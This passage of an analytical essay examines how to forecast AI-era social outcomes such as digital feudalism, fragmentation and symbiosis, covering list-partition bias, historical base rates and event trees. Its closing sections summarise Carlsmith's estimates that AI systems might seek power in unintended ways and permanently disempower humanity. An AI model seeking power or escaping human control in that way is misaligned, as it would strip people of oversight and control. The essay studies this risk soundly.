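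Mostaque leaves out many futures that appear on other people's lists. Published lists of AI futures range from five entries, in *Five Worlds of AI*, to more than sixty, in *60+ Possible Futures*. The longer list includes a treaty that keeps computing power below the level dangerous AI would need. It also includes "human retirement", in which AI does all the work and people live at leisure on a fair share of what it produces. That isn't feudalism, and it isn't quite symbiosis, because nobody needs an AI partner to retire. One commenter on the list expected the real future to be a hybrid of several entries.

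In *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, Herrington (2025) tried to guarantee that his list was complete by building it as a tree of yes-or-no questions. These include whether a major catastrophe happens, whether anyone creates a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms all humans at every mental task), and whether AI takes over. The answers for any possible world lead to one of twelve outcomes, though he concedes that many worlds would be ambiguous on at least one question.

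Several of his questions have explicit thresholds. "Kill everyone" means the population falls by more than 99.9% within a century of the takeover, and AI is "centralised" if ten or fewer companies have roughly sole influence over how people use it. Other thresholds would be much harder to check, such as whether more than half of the people in a future world would, on full reflection, prefer being alive to being dead.

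The tree also shows why ownership can't define feudalism by itself. In Herrington's best outcome, a few firms control the AI but society as a whole decides what values it follows. In another, the AI's creators control it and choose its values themselves. The number of companies would be the same in both. Fragmentation, where life depends greatly on where you live, has no branch of its own because Herrington treats it as several outcomes at once.

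### How long does an end state have to last?

A state of society counts as an end state only if it lasts. Pesce expects power to stay concentrated only until there is "another phase change". The comparison with the Middle Ages partly supports him, because lords' rights over French peasants lasted for centuries before the Revolution abolished them in the 1790s.

Small differences in stability add up over time. Suppose, using invented rates, that a form of society has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. The chance that it survives a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the yearly chance is 0.1% instead, it survives a century about 90% of the time. The two societies would look almost the same to the people living in them for the first ten years, so an observer in 2040 could see that feudalism had arrived and still not know whether it was an end state.

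Herrington gives two reasons to expect the end states to last longer than history suggests. Science may approach the limit of what is possible, so technology would stop upsetting the social order. A ruling superintelligence would probably keep the same values and keep enforcing them. These arguments are stronger for worlds that AI controls than for one controlled by five companies run by people, because people can quarrel or die and companies can go bankrupt. When a reader questioned whether some of his twelve outcomes were stable, Herrington replied that he meant states that would dominate for centuries or perhaps a millennium, not forever.

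The date of the count can matter as much as the definition. Fragmentation could be an intermediate stage, as in Hammond's scenario, where the breakdown of the state leads to private rule. Suppose 50 of 100 timelines are fragmented in 2035, but most of those 50 have become feudal by 2100. The share of fragmented timelines would be 50% in 2035 and perhaps 10% in 2100. Mostaque writes that his timelines "end" in feudalism or fragmentation, but chapter 16, on the Intelligent Internet site, gives no date for that end.

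### Three definitions that someone could check

The table below gives one possible definition of each future, with illustrative thresholds. Judging the outcome in 2040 leaves about a decade after Mostaque's thousand days for society to settle, and a second ruling in 2060 could show whether the result had lasted.

| Future | What to measure | Threshold on 31 December 2040 | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
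| Digital feudalism | Who runs AI computing, and where people of working age get their income | Five or fewer companies run at least 75% of the world's AI computing, and most people aged 25–60 get over half their income from state or company payments that are neither wages nor returns on their own property | The payments come from a public fund that owns most of the AI companies |
| Great fragmentation | Whether people in one bloc can reach the other bloc's websites | Two blocs, each with at least 10% of world output, each block more than half of the other's 100 most visited sites | One bloc blocks the other's sites, but the other doesn't retaliate |
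| Human symbiosis | Who controls people's AI agents, and who runs AI computing | At least 75% of the world's adults have an agent that they can move to another supplier with its memory intact, and the five largest companies run no more than half of AI computing | Everyone has such an agent, but the five largest companies run 60% of the computing |

None of the three is true today. Most people of working age in rich countries still live on wages. China blocks many of the most popular Western sites, but Western countries leave most Chinese sites open. The age limits keep ordinary pensioners from counting as digital serfs.

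The public fund is the hardest borderline case. Suppose that in 2040 four companies run 90% of AI computing, and the world's governments together own most of their shares through funds like Norway's. Each government pays its citizens a yearly dividend, and most people live on it. This counts as feudalism under the table's wording, because the money comes from the state. But unlike serfs, these citizens can vote for a bigger dividend or for new managers.

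One fix is to count the dividend as income from property when the fund is accountable to an elected parliament. Somebody then has to decide which parliaments are properly elected, perhaps by using an existing index of democracy. This leaves fewer borderline cases, though it doesn't remove them all. It can also change forecasts considerably. Someone who thinks such funds are likely might lower their probability of feudalism from 50% to 30% because of this clause alone, even though they still expect the same things to happen.

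Feudalism and symbiosis can't both occur under these definitions, because feudalism requires five companies to run at least 75% of the computing and symbiosis requires them to run no more than half. Fragmentation can occur with either or with neither. A complete list therefore has six entries: feudalism, symbiosis or neither, each in a world that is fragmented or not. The entry with no feudalism, symbiosis or fragmentation covers many outcomes, including human retirement, extinction and an economy much like today's.

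### The same ignorance, three different answers

A reader who has no idea which of Mostaque's three futures is most likely might give each an equal chance. Feudalism or fragmentation would then have a two in three chance, or 67%. If the reader adds three futures that Mostaque leaves out, the list also includes these: governments ban advanced AI, AI kills everyone, and most people keep working in an economy much like the present one. An even split over all six lowers the chance of feudalism or fragmentation to two in six, or 33%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about the world.

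The odds of a bad future can go up just as easily. If we divide feudalism into Mostaque's global duchies and Hammond's company towns, and fragmentation into a world of two blocs and a world of many, but keep symbiosis as a single entry, four of the five futures are bad. Giving each future equal probability then puts the chance of a bad one at 80%. The six entries that follow from the table's definitions bring the figure back to 67%, since four of them involve feudalism, fragmentation or both. Even a complete list without overlaps doesn't show how likely each entry is.

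Experiments suggest that people start near an even split and don't move far enough away from it, though few people would defend one as a considered forecast. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives an example from Fox and Rottenstreich (2003). Asking whether next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven. The questions have the same answer, but in four studies people's estimates leaned towards one half with wording like the first and towards one seventh with wording like the second.

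Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied the same bias, which they call partition dependence, in the lists that professional analysts use. Across five studies, people's probabilities leaned towards an even split over whatever categories were listed, whether these were distinct events or ranges of a continuous quantity. People who knew more about the subject showed less of the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes drawing up such lists, showed some.

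Knowledge may do less to move people away from even odds when they forecast the end state of society than when they forecast a football match. Someone who follows football has seen thousands of matches and so has reason to favor one team. Even an expert on AI has no comparable record of societies to learn from.

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a blend of the support a person sees for an event and an even split. In a simple version,

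$$\text{stated probability} = (1-\lambda)\,b + \lambda\,\frac{k}{n}$$

where *b* is what the person would say without the bias, *n* is the number of entries on the list, *k* is how many of them the event covers, and λ is the strength of the pull towards even odds. Imagine someone whose unbiased view is 40% feudalism, 30% fragmentation and 30% anything else, with λ at 0.4. Given a list of those three entries, they put feudalism or fragmentation at 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 69%. If the list divides "anything else" into four named futures, they say 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 2/6, or about 55%. Both the views and the pull are invented, but a difference of 14 points could easily decide whether a writer says "the vast majority" or "slightly more than half".

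### Describing a future in more detail

The wording of an entry can change its odds even when the number of entries stays the same. In Tversky and Koehler (1994), *Support Theory*, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can get different answers. "Death due to an accident" covers exactly the same deaths as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident". But the longer version reminds people of causes they had overlooked, so they generally judge it more probable. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. They write the judged probability that *A* happens rather than *B* as

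$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where *s* is the support for each description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Suppose someone gives a support of 1 to "symbiosis" and 3 to "feudalism or fragmentation". Symbiosis gets 1/4, or 25%. Now spell out the bad futures as corporate monopoly, mass dependence on a basic income, closed national internets, a secret arms race, or any other form of feudalism or fragmentation. If that raises their support to 5, symbiosis falls to 1/6, or 17%, although the longer description covers nothing new. (People can also wrongly judge a story more probable when extra details narrow it, which is a separate error called the conjunction fallacy.)

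Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. When people judged more than two outcomes separately, their probabilities tended to add up to more than 100%. For exactly two outcomes, support theory predicts a total of 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues later found totals above 100% in some cases and below it in others, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. These errors vary too much in size for us to correct Mostaque's odds by subtracting a standard amount.

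Mostaque gives the odds as frequencies, "out of a hundred possible timelines", which may reduce the problem slightly. Tversky and Koehler found that the excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies than when they estimated probabilities. A reader who counts timelines may remember that the counts for all the outcomes have to add up to a hundred.

A missing entry causes the opposite problem. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram left out several major causes, people should have moved all of the probability of those causes to "other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Fox and Clemen argue that this happens partly because people are pulled towards even odds, and not only because the missing causes are harder to think of. Readers of a list of three futures with no "other" entry have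 even less to remind them of what it omits.

### A possible case among AI researchers

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) polled 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% among the ways it might have happened: a single hostile superintelligence, many AIs that seek influence and then fail catastrophically, AIs that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, war, misuse, and "other scenarios".

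The average answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 15% and 18%, close to the 17% that an even split over six options would give. Three of the scenarios involve AI with the wrong goals, and the median researcher gave those three a combined 50%, the same as an even split would.

This looks like partition dependence, but individual answers were far from even. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of the researchers gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Strong but conflicting opinions can average out to a nearly even split. "Other scenarios" also had the highest median, at 20%, so these researchers hadn't forgotten the futures missing from the list, as the people with the car diagram largely had. However, they reported little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who are that unsure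 have less reason to depart from even odds.

The survey also shows how hard it is to keep scenarios separate. Its description of misuse excluded misuse in a war that AI had helped to cause, so that one catastrophe wouldn't fit under two headings. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett still acknowledged problems with overlap.

A second version of the survey could have tested for partition dependence. Half of the researchers, chosen at random, would get a list that merged the three wrong-goals scenarios into one, leaving four options. If they still gave the merged scenario about 50%, splitting it into three had made little difference. If their answer fell towards 25%, much of the original 50% had come from the way the list was split.

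Clemen and Ulu's model also suggests a way to remove the bias from one person's answers. If the person above, whose unbiased view is 40% feudalism and 30% fragmentation, answers only yes-or-no questions, the pull is always towards one half. They put feudalism at 44%, fragmentation at 38%, and either of the two at 62%. Subtracting 38 from 62 leaves 24 for feudalism, and subtracting 44 from 62 leaves 18 for fragmentation. The ratio of 24 to 18 is the same as the ratio of 40 to 30, so the subtraction recovers how much more likely this person thinks feudalism is than fragmentation. The method works only if the pull is equally strong in every question, and it can't correct for a future that nobody thought to ask about.

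## Estimating from how past societies changed

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called a reference class. Someone planning a new kitchen, for example, can usually estimate the time better by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took than by imagining each stage of the work, because the neighbours' times include delays nobody planned for. Many societies have gone through upheavals and ended up with power concentrated in a few hands, divided among rivals or widely shared. These outcomes correspond loosely to Mostaque's feudalism, fragmentation and symbiosis, so history might supply base rates for them.

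The forecaster chooses a reference class, counts how often each outcome occurred, corrects the count if there are few cases, and adjusts for whatever is different now. For example, if all three societies in a reference class ended with concentrated power, the raw frequency is 100%, but three cases are too few to justify certainty about a fourth.

The usual remedy is a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If an outcome occurred *s* times in *n* cases, its probability in the next case is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives 4/5, or 80%, for three out of three. Laplace assumed that before anyone looks at the cases, every possible underlying rate *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. He then averaged the rates, giving more weight to those that would make the observed count more probable:

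$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^s(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^s(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With no cases at all, the rule gives "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each. For a list of *k* outcomes, the matching formula is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + *k*), so with a three-way list and the same three societies, the probability of concentrated power is 4/6, or 67%. The length of the list therefore still affects the answer when cases are scarce, but it hardly matters when there are many. For example, 20 out of 168 is 11.9%, and Laplace's rule raises it only to 12.4%.

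### A database of 168 crises

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes CrisisDB, a uniform record of 168 historical crises and the largest attempt to count how societies come through upheaval. The team includes Peter Turchin, who predicted in 2010 that the years around 2020 would be turbulent. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) explains that the researchers asked historians and searched the literature for periods when unrest or institutional failure seemed to be rising compared with roughly the previous fifty years. They found 250 such periods and kept the 168 with enough data. These crises date from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century and lasted a median of 22 years.

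For each crisis, coders mark each possible consequence on a list as present, absent or unknown, with separate marks for answers they only infer. The raw records in Seshat's *Crisis Consequences* have fifteen fields for turmoil (such as epidemics, civil war, conquest and the killing of a ruler) and six for reforms, including wider voting rights. The researchers add up the turmoil fields to get a severity score.

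Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) write in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* that "the vast majority of cases" ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or complete collapse. In an interview excerpted by Quotewise, Turchin said that elites agreed on the right reforms in about 10–15% of cases.

Mostaque also uses the phrase "the vast majority", but CrisisDB doesn't confirm his odds, because a severe crisis can lead to almost any distribution of power. France in the late sixteenth century is among the worst cases, with religious wars, an assassinated king and over three million dead. Yet the country didn't break up, and the Bourbon kings who took over built one of the most centralised monarchies in Europe. The score also has separate fields for whether a revolution happened and whether it succeeded, so a revolution that gave ordinary people more power could get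 a higher turmoil score than one that failed.

Other counts bear more directly on who ends up with power. Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) reports figures from Turchin's book *End Times*, for which his team coded about a hundred crises. In 75% of them there was a revolution, a civil war or both, and in 60% the state ceased to exist. But the 60% combines conquest by a rival, which puts more territory under one ruler, with break-up, which does the opposite.

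FJehn reports that only about 5% of the 168 crises ended in some kind of collapse, which seems inconsistent with 60% of states coming to an end. The case of Monte Albán, the capital of a Zapotec state in southern Mexico, helps explain the difference. Around 900 CE the state gave way to some 15 to 20 smaller ones that often fought each other, while the valley's population kept growing. The coders marked fragmentation as present and collapse as absent, so the 5% does not measure the chance of losing a central government.

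Reform was uncommon overall, but it followed 65% of crises that included a revolution and 23% of those that didn't. A forecaster who treats any reform as a sign of shared power will therefore get a much higher figure than Turchin's 10–15% from the same history. Even the right CrisisDB field might not show whether power was shared, since a reform can help people without giving them power. *State Crisis Theory* (Hartley 2024) lists entrenchment, reform, breakdown and collapse as the possible results of a state crisis. Entrenchment is a fair match for concentrated power, and breakdown may lead to divided power, but these categories can't be read directly from CrisisDB's fields.

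### Democracies that decline and recover

Data on democracies give a more hopeful answer. V-Dem asks experts on each country to rate things like election fairness and press freedom, and combines their ratings into an index from 0 to 1. Its episodes dataset lists periods when the index fell by at least 0.1 in total, starting with a year in which it fell by at least 0.01. A decline counts as a turnaround, or U-turn, if a recovery closely follows it and is linked to it (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, *When Autocratization is Reversed*, 2024).

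V-Dem found that 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 ended in a U-turn after democracy had broken down. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of the research on a European Commission site, reports that democracy declined but survived in another 11%, often because the aspiring autocrat made a serious mistake such as mismanaging the economy. If democracy counts as widely shared power, power ended up shared in 57% of these episodes and concentrated in the other 43%.

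Small changes to the question can change these figures considerably. Over the last thirty years, democracy recovered in 54% of the cases where it had broken down. The same recoveries followed only 42% of all declines, because some declines never reached a breakdown.

Recoveries also often fail to last. Of the countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, nearly 90% failed to keep their restored level of democracy for five years. If that held for every U-turn since 1900, only about 5% of declines would have led to a lasting recovery, and the proportion ending with power widely shared would fall from 57% to about 16%. This test is harsh because a country can slip a little and still be a democracy, but an end state has to last much longer than five years.

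### States that merge or break up

Political scientists also keep lists of states, which show whether power over territory has become more concentrated or more divided. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *States and their international relations since 1816*, identified 482 sovereign states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2016, and recorded when each began and ended. About 195 countries exist today, so roughly 60% of the states on the list have disappeared. (The sum is approximate, partly because some states, such as Estonia, disappeared and came back.)

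Larger states absorbed many of the lost ones. Piedmont and Naples became parts of Italy, and European empires took over kingdoms across Africa and Asia. A forecaster in 1914 looking back over the previous century would have expected the number of states to keep falling. But the empires then broke up, and the number of states has roughly tripled since 1945. Whether the base rate favours concentration or division therefore depends on where in the two centuries the forecaster starts counting.

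Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, would be an attractive fourth class because AI may be another. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list about two dozen of them, starting with the domestication of plants, but don't sort societies by who held power afterwards. Someone would have to make that judgement for each technology, and some would be hard to classify, such as printing, which helped both Protestant rebels and the governments that wanted to tax them.

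The table puts the same question to the three classes that do have counts.

| Reference class | Power concentrated | Power divided | Power widely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past crises (CrisisDB) | Part of the 60% that ended in conquest or break-up | The rest of that 60% | 10–15%, if successful reform counts |
| Democracies in decline, 1900–2023 (V-Dem) | 43% | Not counted | 57% |
| Sovereign states, 1816–2016 (Butcher and Griffiths) | About 60% disappeared, many of them into larger states | The number of states has roughly tripled since 1945 | Not counted |

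The chance of widely shared power is more than four times as high in V-Dem's class as in CrisisDB. Some of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count. V-Dem measures who holds power inside a country, and a list of states shows how many countries there are, so neither is enough to estimate the odds of all three of Mostaque's futures. Combining them isn't straightforward either, because a world of many states can consist of democracies or dictatorships.

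### Choosing the class chooses the answer

The United States today is a democracy whose institutions are under strain, a very unequal society of the kind Turchin studies, and a great power with a rival. All three descriptions are true, but each places the country in a different reference class with a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A life insurer faces the same problem with a customer who smokes and runs marathons, but is more likely to have records of similar people than a forecaster is to have records of similar societies.

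It's tempting to think that only people who define probability as a frequency have to worry about this. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that other theories of probability have their own versions of it. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief can price a bet on feudalism without naming any class. But if the price is meant to reflect evidence from history, the person still has to decide which history is relevant. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar argument, that calling probabilities degrees of belief leaves open which facts ought to constrain them. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the reference class problem to object to estimates of extinction risk from AI.)

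Narrowing the reference class to societies that resemble today's doesn't give a reliable probability if the cases were chosen for their outcomes. Chartist England and the Progressive Era United States, both in CrisisDB, were industrialising countries with elected legislatures that came through a crisis fairly well. From two successes in two cases, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance of success in the next. But Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) chose both cases for *Crises Averted*, along with early Republican Rome and nineteenth-century Russia, because the worst didn't happen. The 75% therefore doesn't estimate how often societies avoid disaster, though the cases can suggest how they do it.

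Narrowing to a subgroup would help more if known features of a society predicted what happened to it. In the full CrisisDB sample, the consequences of a crisis were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, and there was no "typical" crisis. This makes it harder to find a single precedent that fits AI, but it also makes the choice of subgroup within CrisisDB less important. If little distinguishes the societies that fared well, the overall rate may be about as good a guess as any, though we still have to choose between CrisisDB and V-Dem.

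*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can limit the problem for someone who estimates many individual probabilities at once, but can't solve it for a single individual. A bank with a million borrowers, for example, can check which ways of grouping them give accurate predictions. Forecasters can't do the same for the transition to advanced AI, because there is only one to forecast.

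### Linked cases and missing records

Laplace's rule treats each case as a separate trial, like a coin toss, but societies often change together. Many states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed at about the same time at the end of the Bronze Age, though the Phoenician city-states were relatively unharmed. After 1945, dozens of colonies became independent within a few years of each other, partly because the same few empires were giving them up. If ten states break up for the same reason, they should count as closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

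A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each linked group and *ρ* is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. As an invented example, suppose 168 crises come in groups of seven with a correlation of 0.5. They count as only 168/4, or 42, independent cases. The 95% margin of error around a rate of 60% grows from about 7 percentage points either way to about 15.

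The same society can also appear more than once with different results. From 494 to 287 BCE, Rome's poorer citizens repeatedly protested, and the elite responded by cancelling debts and giving them a say in lawmaking. Hoyer and colleagues count this as a crisis averted. In 133 BCE, a mob of senators murdered Tiberius Gracchus, a reformer who was trying to address much the same grievances. A century of sporadic civil war followed, and Rome ended up under an emperor. A forecaster would therefore have counted Rome as a case of shared power in 200 BCE but of concentrated power two centuries later.

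Gaps in the records can also bias the count. The first nine records in Seshat's list mostly describe societies known from archaeology. Coders marked fragmentation as present, or inferred it, in five of the nine. They marked an extension of voting rights as absent in two and unknown in seven. Leaving out the unknowns gives zero cases in two, or a probability of 25% under Laplace's rule. Treating them as absent gives zero in nine, or 9%. Nine records are far too few for an estimate, but in this example the result depends heavily on how the researcher treats the unknowns.

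Mild crises are especially easy to miss, because chroniclers rarely write about civil wars that didn't happen. In eighth-century Indonesia, ruling families of different religions competed for control of the Medang kingdom without much violence, and many historians don't call this a crisis. If, for example, 20 of the 168 recorded crises ended mildly and 60 more mild ones went unrecorded, counting the missing ones would raise the rate of mild endings from 12% to 35% (80 of 228).

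The lists of states had a similar fault. An older standard list, from the Correlates of War project, included only states that had diplomatic relations with Britain and France. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, complained that this rule, together with an inconsistent size requirement, left out whole groups of states. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who worked mainly from the older list, found that about a third of states had died by 2000. The figure is closer to 60% on Butcher and Griffiths's longer list. The great powers often conquered the states that had never exchanged ambassadors with them, so leaving those states out made states in general look much safer than they were.

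### No past society could do without its workers

The most serious fault, which better records wouldn't fix, is that every society in these datasets needed most of its people to work, and many needed them to fight. This need seems to explain some of the good outcomes. Hoyer and colleagues think Rome's elite gave up some wealth and privilege because it depended on poorer citizens to fight and produce food. Rome was at war in almost every decade of the crisis, so it could hardly do without them. If AI took over farming and fighting, the elite would lose that reason to compromise, as Drago and Laine argue about modern governments.

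Workers have not always done well when their labour was needed. The Black Death killed a large share of the population in England and Egypt, which made labour scarce in both. English workers gained wealth and rights, while Egypt's Mamluk rulers responded mainly with repression. Scarce labour gave workers bargaining power, but rulers could still resist it. This suggests that automation, by weakening that bargaining power, would make shared power less likely, though it doesn't show by how much.

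Laplace's rule can't supply the missing amount, because its result depends on how many technologies the forecaster lists. None of the two dozen earlier general-purpose technologies made human labour unnecessary, so the rule gives the next one a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, of doing so. With a list of 100 technologies, the chance would fall to about 1%, though AI would be just as capable. A forecaster can find partial comparisons, such as rentier states, or generate artificial cases with computer models of state formation, but no past society has been able to do without human labour.

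### What a rough base rate is good for

Defenders of base rates reply that a forecaster who ignores history has to start from somewhere too, usually from a vivid story. A base rate at least forces people to say how far they are moving away from the record. The adjustment is easiest to see in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the new evidence if the outcome happens}}{\text{chance of the new evidence if it doesn't}}$$

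Suppose "the vast majority" means that widely shared power has a 5% chance (odds of about 0.05). To reach that figure, someone who starts from V-Dem's 57% (odds of 1.33) needs evidence about 25 times as likely in a future without widely shared power as in one with it. Someone who starts from 12.5%, the middle of Turchin's range, needs evidence less than three times as likely. Two people could therefore agree that AI makes widely shared power less likely and still disagree about whether the effect is large enough to support Mostaque's odds.

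Past cases are a useful check on a forecast when several reasonable reference classes give similar answers, the cases are numerous and fairly independent, and the causes of the past outcomes still operate. The question of whether a democracy that breaks down in the next few years can recover comes close to meeting these conditions. Democracy came back in 54% of the breakdowns of the last thirty years, but many recoveries didn't last. Anyone who forecasts that recovery is almost impossible, or that it will last, would need to explain the cases that went the other way.

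The same record is much weaker evidence about a society in which machines do nearly all the work. Even a forecaster who settled on one reference class would have to guess how much to adjust for automation, with no past case to measure it by. If the adjustment could plausibly divide the odds by anything from 2 to 25, V-Dem's 57% would fall to between 40% and 5%.

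## Multiplying the steps that lead to an end state

A forecaster with no close precedent can still split the question into smaller ones for which there is some evidence, such as how fast firms adopt new machines, how long monopolies last and how readily governments tax the rich. An event tree combines this evidence by breaking an outcome into steps and giving each step a conditional probability, which is the chance that it happens if all the earlier steps have happened.

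Event trees became well known in 1975 through a study of American nuclear reactors. In a typical path, a pipe breaks, the emergency cooling fails and the containment building leaks. Hardly any reactor had suffered an accident like that, but engineers had records of how often pipes and pumps failed.

For three steps *A*, *B* and *C*, the probability of the whole path is

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

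where the bar means "given". If several paths lead to the same outcome, the forecaster multiplies along each path and adds the results.

### An illustrative tree for digital feudalism

The case for feudalism as the default suggests four steps. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that AI comes to do most paid work. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a few firms keep ownership. If they do, there is a 50% chance that governments don't correct this, and if governments don't, a 40% chance that the arrangement lasts fifty years.

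| Where the path ends | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't do most paid work | 0.4 | 40% |
| It does, but ownership spreads | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
| A few firms own it, but governments correct this | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 15% |
| Feudalism arrives but ends within fifty years | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 9% |
| Feudalism lasts at least fifty years | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 6% |

Each step toward lasting feudalism has a probability close to 50%. Multiplying the steps gives feudalism a 15% chance of arriving at all, and requiring it to last lowers that to 6%.

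The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Someone slightly gloomier who adds 0.2 to the probability of every step gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 24%, while someone who subtracts 0.2 from each gets 0.7%. Neither would sound extreme on any one step, but their final answers differ by a factor of more than thirty.

We can also work backwards from the conclusion. Suppose feudalism accounts for half of Mostaque's bad timelines, or about 40% of all timelines. To reach 40%, each of the four steps needs a probability of about 80%. A reader who accepts his odds can then ask whether they are 80% sure that governments will fail to act, or that the result will last half a century.

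The 6% covers only one path. Ownership might instead spread at first and then concentrate through mergers (0.3), after which governments don't act (0.5) and the arrangement lasts (0.4). That path adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.8%. Governments might also correct the concentration, and a later government might undo the correction (0.3), with the same 0.4 chance that the arrangement lasts. That adds another 1.8% and brings the total to 9.6%. Hammond's scenario, in which the state breaks down first, would be another path.

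### Carlsmith's tree for power-seeking AI

The best-known event tree about AI estimates the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070 without anyone having intended it, an outcome that isn't on Mostaque's list. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, published it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His tree is about what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate model of what gaining and keeping power would achieve.

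Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own estimates. It later paid the company Good Judgment to put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of the superforecasters and the philosopher David Thorstad, the most sceptical reviewer.

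| Step, given the steps before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
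| This grows until nearly all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could still reach. Carlsmith thinks the fourth step is fairly likely because, by then, unsafe systems would be tempting to use and some companies would be less careful than others. He is less sure of the fifth because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than humans losing control, and a disaster on that scale might provoke a serious response.

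In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new numbers for the steps. Changing each of the first five steps by no more than 12 points, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the total.

A tree is also easy to update. Someone who now considers the first two steps settled can set both to 100%, and Carlsmith's other numbers then give about 10%. But they should also consider whether the way those steps came about makes the later ones more or less likely.

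Thorstad's total is lower than Carlsmith's by a factor of more than 200,000, and nearly all of that difference comes from two steps. If he accepted Carlsmith's 40% for each of the third and fifth steps and kept his other numbers, his total would be 0.7%. The tree shows that they disagree mainly about how hard safe systems are to build and whether a loss of control could become permanent, which they couldn't tell from the totals alone.

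At the other end, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, put the total above 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he called 5% "much too low". *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the gap between reviewers at about six orders of magnitude, though they all used the same framework.

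People can also reach similar totals while disagreeing about the steps. The philosopher Christian Tarsney got 3.5%, close to Carlsmith's figure, but thought the trillion-dollar failure less likely (40%) and the slide from there to total loss of control more likely (50%). The superforecasters' 40% for the last step reflects a different kind of disagreement, because Carlsmith regards that step as largely a question of ethics. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

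Carlsmith didn't move far towards the superforecasters, partly because he didn't find their written arguments persuasive. But he had warned that his numbers were unstable. Low and high guesses for each step gave him totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

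Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They told people about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail felt more probable because it made the description fit Linda better.

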